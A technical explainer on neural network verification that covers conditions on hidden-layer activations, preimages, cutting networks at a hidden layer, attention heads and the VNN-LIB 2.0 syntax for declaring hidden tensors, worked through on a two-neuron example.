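# Conditions on hidden-layer activations in neural network verification, for encoders and attention

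## What does a neural network verifier check, and what are intermediate activations?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set or to find an input in that set for which it fails. A proof covers the whole set, even when the set is infinite, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

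A verifier usually checks narrow properties that people can state mathematically. For example, a slightly brighter photograph should keep its label, or a collision-avoidance system should advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it.

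Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them.

### A network as a graph of operations

A neural network is a graph of simple operations on numbers. Arrows show which results feed into which operations, and they never form a loop. The input nodes hold the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every other node computes one number from the numbers that reach it, and the last nodes give the output.

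Most nodes either compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant or apply a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the result. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without activation functions, a deep network could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum.

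The neurons form layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a vector b and applies the activation function to each entry. Its output is the vector ReLU(Ax + b), with one number per neuron. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows, and later sections return to it. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], and it computes

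    z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
    z2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
    y  = z1 - z2

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (-1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, -1) | 0 | 2 | -2 |

The minimum of y over the input box is -2, because z1 is never negative and z2 never exceeds 2. The input (1, -1) reaches this minimum.

An intermediate activation is the value that a node between a network's input and its output computes for a given input. Here z1 and z2 are intermediate activations, and so are the sums x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 before ReLU is applied. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, intermediate activations change with the input, as the middle columns of the table show.

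### The standard verification problem

The usual problem has three ingredients: a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. The question is whether any input in X leads to an output in U:

    is there an x with x in X and f(x) in U?

This question is the verification query. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) calls its simplest form a reachability formula. This formula describes both sets with linear inequalities joined by "and". The competition's format also allows "or".

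Robustness to small image changes is the best-studied case. Albarghouthi's example uses handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. For an image c that the network labels as a 7, the input set X contains every image in which each of the 784 pixels differs from its counterpart in c by at most 0.1. The network outputs ten scores, one per digit, and the forbidden set U contains every output in which some other digit scores at least as high as the 7. U is therefore defined by nine inequalities joined by "or". If no image in X produces an output in U, then no change within that limit can alter the label. The result holds only for this image and this size of change, so a different picture of a 7 needs its own query.

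A query is satisfiable if an input exists for which all its constraints hold, and unsatisfiable if none exists. Because the query describes a failure, an unsatisfiable result means that the network has the desired property. In the two-neuron example, the query with forbidden outputs y ≤ -1 is satisfiable, and (1, -1) is a counterexample. With forbidden outputs y ≤ -3, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves that y stays above -3 on the whole box.

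Verification is hard in general because each ReLU has two cases, on and off. Fixing the case for every neuron makes the network a linear function, and linear programming then answers the query quickly. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of cases, and even the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 neurons. Bollig gives a proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast on every instance could also quickly solve a large family of difficult search problems. The proof turns any logical puzzle of a standard type (3SAT) into a ReLU network that can reach the forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the competition results show that many practical instances are far easier.

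### Sound, complete and relaxed

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false proof, and complete if it always settles the query given enough time. The two qualities are independent, and some tools in the competition lack one or the other. SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling, and may answer "unsatisfiable" when the sampled outputs stay clear of the forbidden set. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound, since an input it didn't sample could still break the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, is sound but incomplete. It answers "unsatisfiable" only when its computed bounds suffice for a proof, and "unknown" when they don't and its search has found no counterexample. It proved 544 properties in 2026, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, partly because it has results on fewer benchmarks.

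Some tools are designed to be both sound and complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' description of one, PyRAT. They say that its output bounds always contain the true outputs, and that for ReLU networks it always reaches a true or false verdict given enough time. Competition problems have time limits, so even a complete tool can time out without a verdict.

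A tool based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded incorrect results from eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so they don't show how many proofs were false. The scoring penalises incorrect results heavily, with 10 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 150 for an incorrect one.

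Sound methods usually rest on relaxations. A relaxation is a simpler set, usually given by linear inequalities, that contains every value a nonlinear operation can produce. In the two-neuron example the sum s = x1 + x2 lies between -2 and 2, and over that range the graph of ReLU is a bent line. A common relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle:

    z1 ≥ 0,   z1 ≥ s,   z1 ≤ (s + 2)/2

The triangle contains every true pair of s and z1, plus some impossible ones. At s = 0, it includes every z1 from 0 to 1, although ReLU(0) is 0.

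Relaxation loses precision when the verifier bounds z1 + z2 instead of y. The true maximum of z1 + z2 over the box is 2. Bounding each neuron separately gives 2 + 2 = 4, which no input reaches, since z1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1), where z2 is 0. The triangles give a tighter bound. Adding their upper edges gives (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 - x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. So a verifier using only the triangles can prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 3.5 but not that it never exceeds 2.5, though both are true. A relaxation may fail to prove a true property but never proves a false one. Complete verifiers close the gap by splitting the problem into cases and relaxing each case more tightly.

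### Encoders and what stands behind them

Many systems consist of two networks in sequence, or one network with a natural joint in the middle. An encoder E turns an input x into a vector h, and a second network D takes h as its own input:

    h = E(x),   y = D(h),   so   f(x) = D(E(x))

The vector h is the latent representation. D can be a decoder, which turns h into something like an image or a sentence, or a classifier, which turns h into scores for a list of labels. In both cases, h is an intermediate activation of the joined network f and the input to D.

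Where the verifier's network begins therefore matters a good deal, and it differs between the competition's benchmarks. In the safeNLP benchmark, the encoder Sentence-BERT turns sentences into vectors, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts them into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The vectors for many rewordings of a sentence are enclosed in the smallest box that contains them, in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier checks only the classifier on that box, so Sentence-BERT is not part of the query.

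The cGAN benchmark joins two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which is the desired distance to the vehicle, and the second estimates the distance from the image. The whole generated image, which is 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, is therefore an intermediate activation of the joined network. The property compares the desired distance with the estimate and places no condition on the image.

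### One attention head

Attention is the characteristic operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). An attention head lets the output at each position depend on the vectors at other positions.

Stack the n token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Three matrices of learned weights turn X into queries Q, keys K and values V, each again with one row per token. The head then computes

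    S = QK^T / sqrt(d)
    A = softmax(S), applied to each row
    O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The entry S_ij is an attention score, the scaled dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

    A_ij = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_i1) + ... + exp(S_in))

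Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Row i of the output O is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the weights in row i. Suppose a position has scores 0 and ln 3 for two tokens. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If the values are the single numbers 2 and 6, the output is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.

For a given X, Q, K, V, S, A and O are all intermediate activations if the head is part of a larger network. The three weight matrices are not, because they stay the same for every input. With n tokens, each head has n² scores and n² attention weights. A typical layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs and passes the result through a small feed-forward network of the kind described above. The deliberately small vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers with three heads each.

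Transformers can also join an encoder to a decoder. Bollig describes in full the original design, which was for translation. A stack of encoder layers processes the source sentence, and every decoder layer takes its keys and values from the last encoder layer's output but forms its own queries. The latent representation is then a sequence of vectors, one per source token.

The standard verification problem places no condition on any of these tensors (a tensor is a vector, a matrix or a larger array of numbers). Albarghouthi states that the properties in his book concern a network's inputs and outputs, not how the network gets from one to the other. The hidden values are still part of the query, although the usual property does not include them. When Bollig translates a ReLU network into a logical formula, each hidden value becomes its own variable, and equations and case distinctions relate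 it to the previous layer.

Intermediate activations also appear in the files that verifiers read. The competition uses ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of standard operators under an open specification, and the tensors in the graph have names. In a small example from the ONNX documentation, r = MatMul(x, a) is followed by y = Add(r, c), and r is the intermediate result.

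## Why are conditions on inputs and outputs not always enough?

A hidden-layer condition is a constraint, usually a linear inequality, on intermediate activations. It can be used in three ways. In the table, X is the set of allowed inputs, U is the set of forbidden outputs, and C is the set of hidden vectors h that meet the condition.

| Role | Example | Query for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | If the features say that the road bends right, the network never suggests steering hard left | x in X, h in C, y in U |
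| Claim | On every allowed input, a certain attention weight stays above 0.5 | x in X, h not in C |
| Contract | The encoder outputs only vectors in C, and the decoder is safe on every vector in C | x in X, E(x) not in C; and separately h in C, D(h) in U |

The road example comes from *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which examined a driving network developed by Audi. In a contract, the first component guarantees a condition that the second assumes. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the general rule that if one component has the desired property under an assumption A, and the other component guarantees A, then the whole system has the property. The two components may come from different suppliers, for instance when one supplier promises a fair encoding and the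 other builds a classifier on it.

Any ordinary verifier can check a claim about a single hidden layer if the layers after it are removed, because the hidden vector is then the output of a shorter network. The difficulty arises when the condition on the hidden layer is an assumption and the conclusion concerns a later layer.

### Every hidden-layer condition is also a condition on inputs

One could argue that even assuming a hidden-layer condition adds nothing to conditions on inputs. The input determines every intermediate activation, so each hidden-layer condition is met by a definite set of inputs, called its preimage. Anyone who wants to assume the condition could restrict the inputs to its preimage instead.

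This works well in the two-neuron example. The property "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ 0" has a condition on z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at least 1 exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Within the input box, the inputs that satisfy this form the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The property becomes "y ≥ 0 on this triangle", which a short calculation proves. Because x1 is at most 1, x2 is at least 0 everywhere in the triangle. Where x1 > x2, both neurons are on and y = (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0. Elsewhere z2 is 0, so y equals z1, which is at least 1.

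As logic, the argument is correct. Its weakness is that the preimage may be far too large to write down, and the same small network already gives a hint of why. Consider the condition z1 ≥ z2, a single linear inequality on the hidden layer. The inputs (-1, -1) and (1, 0) both meet it, with hidden vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point halfway between them, (0, -0.5), has the hidden vector (0, 0.5) and fails. So the preimage isn't convex (a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), and no list of linear inequalities joined by "and" can describe it. It takes a case for each combination of on and off:

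| z1 | z2 | Region of the input box | Inputs there with z1 ≥ z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 - x2 > 0 | those with x2 ≥ 0 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | all |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 - x2 > 0 | none |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | all |

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) proved the general version for activation patterns, which specify whether each of a chosen set of ReLU neurons is on or off, in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a pattern at one layer a layer property if it implies some desired output. A layer property is convex in the space of values at its layer, but in input space it is a disjunction (an "or") of convex cases, one for each on/off combination of the neurons that feed into the layer. Each case is convex because fixing the states of those neurons makes each value in the pattern a linear function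 of the input. With n feeding neurons there are 2^n cases, though many may be empty.

The group's main example was one of the collision-avoidance networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A pattern at layer 5 for the advice "clear of conflict" held for 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs. The four earlier layers contain 200 neurons, so up to 2^200 on/off combinations could lead to that pattern, each a separate case to prove. The group extracted 3,600 cases, covering 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs, and proved all of them at an average of about a minute each. That is about 60 hours of computing for about 5% of the recorded inputs that fit the pattern. A proof directly at layer 5 used a single condition instead of a very long list of conditions on the inputs, and it finished within five minutes. The comparison is rough, because the group first had to tighten the layer pattern by constraining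 more neurons, and the tightened version may cover fewer inputs.

### How many pieces does a preimage have?

The on/off argument extends from activation patterns to any set of linear inequalities. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes an exact algorithm that works backwards through the layers. Working back through a weighted sum adds no inequalities, because the condition Ch ≤ d on h = Wx + b becomes CWx ≤ d - Cb. But each ReLU layer splits the set according to which of the layer's n neurons are on, so after k layers the result can consist of on the order of 2^(kn) polyhedra (regions cut out by linear inequalities).

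An upper bound like this could be hopelessly pessimistic, so it matters whether any network comes near it. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built one that does have exponentially many pieces. It repeats a small block of three ReLUs:

    m(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) - 4·ReLU(x - 1/2))

On [0, 1], the graph of this function is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output into a second copy of the function gives two tents, a third copy gives four, and k copies give 2^(k-1). If the condition on the last copy is "value at least 0.9", its preimage has one interval around each peak, and these intervals can't be merged because there are gaps between them. With 20 copies, the network has 60 ReLUs and the preimage has 524,288 separate intervals, even though the input is a single number and the hidden-layer condition is a single inequality.

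Telgarsky designed this network to be extreme, and it depends on large weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that representing the sawtooth takes a weight norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights) that grows exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy's output is scaled down to a sixth, the extra teeth vanish. Ordinary networks also appear to stay far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that at random initialisation the average number of patterns is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. In experiments, they found a similar count during training. Forets and Schilling likewise noticed that most of the sets in their backward search were empty.

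These results make the worst case less likely, but they don't make the input description practical. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons and five inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is about 2.4 trillion patterns. That is far below 2^300, or about 10^90, but still too many to write out in a specification. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the bound is larger than 2^300, so it doesn't help.

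There is also reason to expect scattered preimages in networks that work well. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes how early layers can map many separate neighbourhoods of the input space to the same activations, so that later layers treat them alike. Forets and Schilling give a small example in which a network with six hidden neurons had learned the parabola x²/20. Outputs between 100 and 105 came from two separate intervals, one negative and one positive, as they should for a parabola, although the network had put both in the wrong place. Images of one class may be spread out in a similar way. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that the usual input condition, a small box around one reference picture, covers only a tiny convex part of the class.

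An approximate preimage is often enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute one as a union of non-overlapping polytopes, either inside the true preimage or around it, and refine it for as long as the user allows. Which approximation is useful depends on whether the condition is an assumption or a claim. For an assumption, a proof on a set that contains the preimage also covers the preimage. A proof on a smaller set leaves some inputs unchecked, though any counterexample found there is real. A claim holds if all allowed inputs lie inside the smaller set. Computing the exact preimage is still impractical for larger networks, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) calls it intractable.

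### Cutting the network at the hidden layer

If the condition is simple at the hidden layer, why not start there? One could throw away the front of the network, treat the hidden vector as the input, and give an ordinary verifier the rest. For the property "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ 0", what remains is the formula y = z1 - z2. Over the input box each neuron ranges from 0 to 2, and the assumption raises the lower limit of z1 to 1. The query becomes

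    1 ≤ z1 ≤ 2,   0 ≤ z2 ≤ 2,   z1 - z2 < 0

and it is satisfiable. At z = (1, 2) the output is y = -1, which looks like a counterexample to a property that the calculation above proved.

Both neurons are on, so the input must satisfy x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 - x2 = 2. The only solution is x = (1.5, -0.5), but x1 may not exceed 1. No allowed input produces this hidden vector, so the counterexample is false.

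The cut treats z1 and z2 as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. Whenever both neurons are on, z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2. The network can produce only a quarter of the rectangle that the cut query searches. Another quarter has z2 > z1 and would violate the property. These two regions touch only at (1, 1), where y is 0, so every violation the query finds is a pair that the network cannot produce.

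Adding the inequality z1 + z2 ≤ 2 to the cut query fixes it, because z2 can then be at most 1 when z1 ≥ 1, so y can't be negative. But someone has to derive that inequality from the discarded front of the network, and a looser bound isn't enough. The triangle relaxation from the previous section gives z1 + z2 ≤ 3, which still allows (1, 2). Cheng and colleagues had the same problem on a real network. Separate minimum and maximum values for each neuron were often too coarse, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

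### When is a cut still sound?

A proof on the cut network carries over to the whole network if the set S of hidden vectors that the verifier searches contains E(x) for every allowed input x. An allowed input that violated the property would then produce a vector in S that meets the assumption and leads to a forbidden output, so if S has no such vector, no allowed input violates the property. Cheng and colleagues state this as two lemmas, one with S as the entire space of hidden vectors and one with a smaller set that still contains every reachable vector. A set built only from activations seen on sample data is not guaranteed to contain every reachable vector, so a proof that uses it covers only inputs whose activations fall inside the set.

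S may contain hidden vectors that no input produces, so a counterexample found in S has to be checked against the earlier layers of the network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a verifier, DLV, that does this by mapping each hidden vector that violates the property back to the input layer. If DLV finds a matching input, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it moves on to the next layer.

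If the decoder must be safe with any encoder that satisfies the contract, then a bad vector in C means the decoder violates the contract, even if the current encoder never outputs that vector. The same vector would be a false alarm if the goal were only to check whether these two particular networks are safe together.

Cuts save a lot of work when used carefully. Gopinath and colleagues wanted to prove that a collision-avoidance network reports "clear of conflict" for every input in a certain region. They took a pattern at layer 5, tightened it, and proved that the tightened pattern leads to the right advice. They then proved that every input in the region produces that pattern. With the Reluplex solver, the two proofs took seven minutes in total, while a direct proof took 31. But the method depends on finding a suitable pattern. For two other properties, no single pattern covered all the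 recorded inputs in the region, so the group had to split the region into parts.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) uses cuts because verifiers run out of memory on large networks. Its tool, CoVeNN, breaks the verification of a network into smaller problems and refines any assumptions between them that are too loose. On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers it was compared with.

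A proof about a network's later layers can also be reused for many different conditions on its inputs. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, tested this on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They took images for which they could prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 leaves the label unchanged, then allowed arbitrary changes inside a 2 × 2 patch. In input space the second set isn't contained in the first, since a patch may turn a black pixel white. But at the first hidden layer, the box computed for the patch lay inside the box for the small changes in 61% of cases, and at the fifth layer in 83%. In those cases the verifier can stop at that layer, because it has already proved that everything in the larger box gets the same label. The overlap is partly an artefact of computed boxes growing looser from layer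 to layer. Fischer and colleagues suspect that similar images also move closer together as the network turns pixels into features.

The time saved varies widely between networks. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured it on queries that let an attacker change a few pixels anywhere in the image. In one test, with a fixed choice of layers, the stored regions covered 87% of the queries for one digit network and made verification 1.91 times as fast. For another digit network, trained to resist attacks but not to be provably robust, they covered 0.5% and made verification slower. A ReLU neuron is undecided for a query if its input can be either positive or negative. A region that covers many queries must leave a neuron undecided if it is undecided for any of them. When the undecided neurons differ from query to query, the region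 becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore sample 200 queries per image first, and skip the stored regions where they wouldn't save time.

When the question is whether an actual input can break a property, the safe course is to keep the whole network in the query and state the condition inside it:

    -1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1,   z1 ≥ 1,   y < 0,
    with z1 and y computed from x1 and x2

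The vector (1, 2) is no longer available, and the query is unsatisfiable, as it should be. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines queries with hidden-layer conditions in this way, with the solver searching only for inputs and the network computing every hidden value from them. In a format that knows only inputs and outputs, a user can get the same query by adding z1 to the network's outputs, but the file being verified then differs from the one in use. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to the similar practice of merging several networks into one file before verification.

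## How is a hidden-layer condition written down?

Until December 2025, the property format used in the competition could not express a hidden-layer condition. That format, VNN-LIB 1.0, has variables only for the input and output of a single network. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes a property as a text file in the syntax of SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that decide logical formulas containing arithmetic. The paper's general definition of a property allows conditions on hidden values, because it is a formula over the network's input and the output of every operation in the network. However, the syntax in the paper covers only a condition on the input and a condition on the output.

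For the two-neuron network, the query with forbidden outputs y ≤ -1 looks like this:

    (assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
    (assert (<= X_0  1.0))
    (assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
    (assert (<= X_1  1.0))
    (assert (<= Y_0 -1.0))

Each inner bracket starts with its operator, so the first line means x1 ≥ -1. Indices start at zero, so X_0 and X_1 are the two inputs, and Y_0 is the output. All the assertions must hold at once. The format has no name for z1.

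Version 1.0 also has no written grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. Descriptions of what it can express disagree. Roy and colleagues say it has the same arithmetic operations as its successor, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express.

### Editing the model instead

A user of version 1.0 who needs z1 has to change the network file. The simplest change is the one already mentioned, making z1 an output. Since the format assumes a single output tensor, the edited file joins z1 and y into one vector, so that Y_0 is z1 and Y_1 is y. The property "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ 0" then has this query, after the four input bounds:

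    (assert (>= Y_0 1.0))
    (assert (<  Y_1 0.0))

The assumption z1 ≥ 1 is now one of the output conditions, but the solver solves the same problem whichever constraint the user considers the assumption.

Another option is to append layers that work out whether the condition holds. For this property, two more operations are enough:

    v = y + ReLU(1 - z1 - y)

The right-hand side equals the larger of 1 - z1 and y, so v is negative exactly when z1 > 1 and y < 0. The user can give the solver the longer network and ask whether v can be negative. This is the original question except at the boundary z1 = 1, and it uses only one output number and layer types that nearly every verifier handles. Agate, the prototype from the 2026 competition, does something similar automatically by combining the network and the specification into a single model that expresses whether the query is satisfiable.

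For properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network, people have merged the ONNX files into one. The cGAN benchmark merges its image generator and its distance estimator this way.

Merging can slow verification, as Roy and colleagues point out. If a merged file contains two copies of the same network, the solver treats them as one large graph and can't reuse one copy's bounds for the other. They also object, as noted in the previous section, that the merged file isn't the one in use. VNN-LIB keeps the property and the model in separate files so that a verifier can work on the deployed model itself. After merging, someone has to show that the new file computes the same thing as the old ones.

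How much this matters depends on the edit. A file with one extra entry in its list of outputs is easy to compare with the original, because every operation is unchanged. Merged networks and appended layers take more checking. Leaving the file untouched does not remove the problem entirely, because solvers translate the network after loading it. For example, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, converts the imported network to its own format, according to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. A user who leaves the file alone relies on the solver's developers to translate it correctly, which is probably still better than relying on a separate script for every property.

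### Declaring a hidden tensor in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard began as a project of two master's students at the University of Western Australia. Their supervisor, Daggitt, circulated a first draft in July 2025 that already listed hidden layers among the additions (Daggitt 2025, *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*). Daggitt announced the finished document on 14 December (Daggitt 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The paper by Roy and colleagues on the theory behind it followed in May 2026.

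A VNN-LIB 2.0 query has a version line, then one or more network declarations, then the assertions. Here is the two-neuron property as a complete query for an ONNX file with three operations: a matrix multiplication that computes the two sums, a ReLU whose output tensor is named "relu_out", and a second matrix multiplication that computes y.

    (vnnlib-version 2.0)

    (declare-network f
      (declare-input  X real [1,2])
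      (declare-hidden Z real [1,2] "relu_out")
      (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

    (assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
    (assert (<= X[0,0]  1.0))
    (assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
    (assert (<= X[0,1]  1.0))
    (assert (>= Z[0,0]  1.0))
    (assert (<  Y[0,0]  0.0))

The version line lets a tool detect a query written for a different version. `declare-network` names a network f, and the user links that name to an ONNX file when starting the solver. The file doesn't have to use that name.

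`declare-input` gives the input a variable name, an element type and a shape. The shape [1,2] means one row of two numbers, so X[0,0] is x1 and X[0,1] is x2. `declare-output` does the same for the output. The names X and Y can also be chosen freely, because the solver matches declared inputs and outputs to those in the file by their order.

`declare-hidden` has a fourth part, the string "relu_out", which names the intermediate tensor. The name is needed because a network can have hundreds of these tensors, and their order would not reliably identify one. The string refers to a node's output rather than the node, since one ONNX node can have several outputs. A network declaration can contain any number of hidden declarations. Once declared, Z can be used like any other variable, and Z[0,0] is z1.

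The first four assertions describe the input box, the fifth is the assumption z1 ≥ 1, and the last is the violation y < 0. A condition may also relate several values, such as z1 ≥ z2. Its preimage took three separate regions to describe, but the condition itself is written in one line: `(assert (>= Z[0,0] Z[0,1]))`.

The type `real` specifies exact arithmetic, which the proof in the previous section also used. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, such as those of the ONNX type float32, and many solvers ignore the rounding. Roy and colleagues chose not to exclude those solvers. A query author who uses `real` throughout lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the rounded computation. A query that used float32 instead would be about the rounded computation.

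Roy and colleagues say that hidden declarations are useful for reasoning about attention and about encodings in encoder-decoder models, but they don't work through a query of either kind. Their example illustrates the syntax with a 28 × 28 input, a hidden vector of 128 numbers and ten outputs. Its assertions constrain one input value, one hidden value and one output value.

### What the solver searches for

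The solver searches only over inputs. Running the network on a candidate input X fixes every other declared variable, so each assertion is either true or false. The table shows this for the query above with four candidate inputs.

| Input X | Z | Y | Is Z[0,0] ≥ 1? | Is Y[0,0] < 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, -1) | (0, 2) | -2 | no | yes |
| (1, -0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | -1 | no | yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | yes | no |
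| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | yes | no |

No input gets a "yes" in both columns, so the query is unsatisfiable. When a query is satisfiable, the solver returns values only for the inputs, and running the network on them gives the hidden values.

The third row shows that strict inequalities matter. At (1, 0) the output is exactly 0, so if the last line were "at most 0" instead of "below 0", the query would be satisfiable and the solver would report a counterexample to a true property. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities at the time of the 2026 competition. For such a tool, the query's author could write `(<= Y[0,0] -0.001)`, but an unsatisfiable result would prove only that y stays above -0.001. The organisers gave full points for counterexamples whose outputs missed a constraint by no more than 0.0001, provided that the inputs met theirs exactly. Under that rule, (1, 0) would count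 as a counterexample even to the strict query, though it could not overturn another solver's correct proof. The rule doesn't mention hidden values.

This meaning was hard to define mathematically because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from any model format and leave the details to the format. They call this list a network theory. It includes a set of number types, a way to refer to node outputs and, for each node output, the function that computes it from the network's input. A network's final outputs are the node outputs that the file lists as final. In the formal definition, hidden and output variables therefore get their values in the same way and differ only in how the solver finds the tensor.

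The group also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its definitions fit together. The check doesn't cover what ONNX operations compute, which the standard takes as given.

### What type checking catches

Some mistakes are visible in the query alone. A type checker rejects an index outside the declared shape, a variable that no network declares, or a comparison between numbers of different types. Hidden declarations also need a check against the model. Roy and colleagues give this rule:

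    declare-hidden v τ s u   fits model m
    if m has a node output u with element type τ and shape s

If the ONNX file has no tensor called "relu_out", or has one with three numbers instead of two, the query is ill-typed and has no meaning for that model. For a `real` query, only the shape has to match, not the number type.

The rule doesn't check whether a condition uses the right tensor. In the two-neuron network, the sums before ReLU have the same shape as the values after it. The condition "at least 1" gives the same result on either tensor, but "equal to 0" does not. After ReLU, z1 is 0 on half of the input box, while the sum x1 + x2 is 0 only on a diagonal line. The same mistake is easy to make with attention, since the scores and weights have the same shape. A condition that some entry is at least 0.5 passes the type checker with either tensor, but it means something quite different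 for the scores than for the weights.

### Two runs in one query

A query can declare several networks, and this makes it possible to compare hidden values between two runs. Suppose someone wants to prove that z1 never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. They can keep the declaration of f and the four input bounds from above, drop the last two assertions, and add

    (declare-network g
      (equal-to f)
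      (declare-input  V real [1,2])
      (declare-hidden W real [1,2] "relu_out")
      (declare-output U real [1,1]))

    (assert (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]))
    (assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
    (assert (<  W[0,0] Z[0,0]))

with the new declaration placed before the first assertion, since the standard doesn't yet allow the two to alternate. The query asks for two inputs where the second has the larger x1 but the smaller z1. There are none, because ReLU(x1 + x2) never decreases as x1 grows. This remains true even though the example sets no upper limit on V.

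The phrase `equal-to f` means that both declarations use the same model file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one for the other. It doesn't cover two different files that compute the same function. The declared inputs and outputs must agree in type and shape, but the second declaration may name different hidden tensors, or none.

`isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same graph and different weights, such as an encoder before and after retraining. The user can ask whether the latent representation of some allowed input differs between the two networks by more than a given amount. The rule requires nothing of hidden declarations here, because corresponding nodes can have different names in the two files.

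The element types of isomorphic networks may also differ, which suits quantised networks, whose numbers have lower precision. But the standard has no automatic conversion between types, so an assertion can't compare a float16 value directly with a float32 value. Comparing them would require declaring both networks as `real`, which leaves out the rounding that quantisation introduces.

### What the language leaves out

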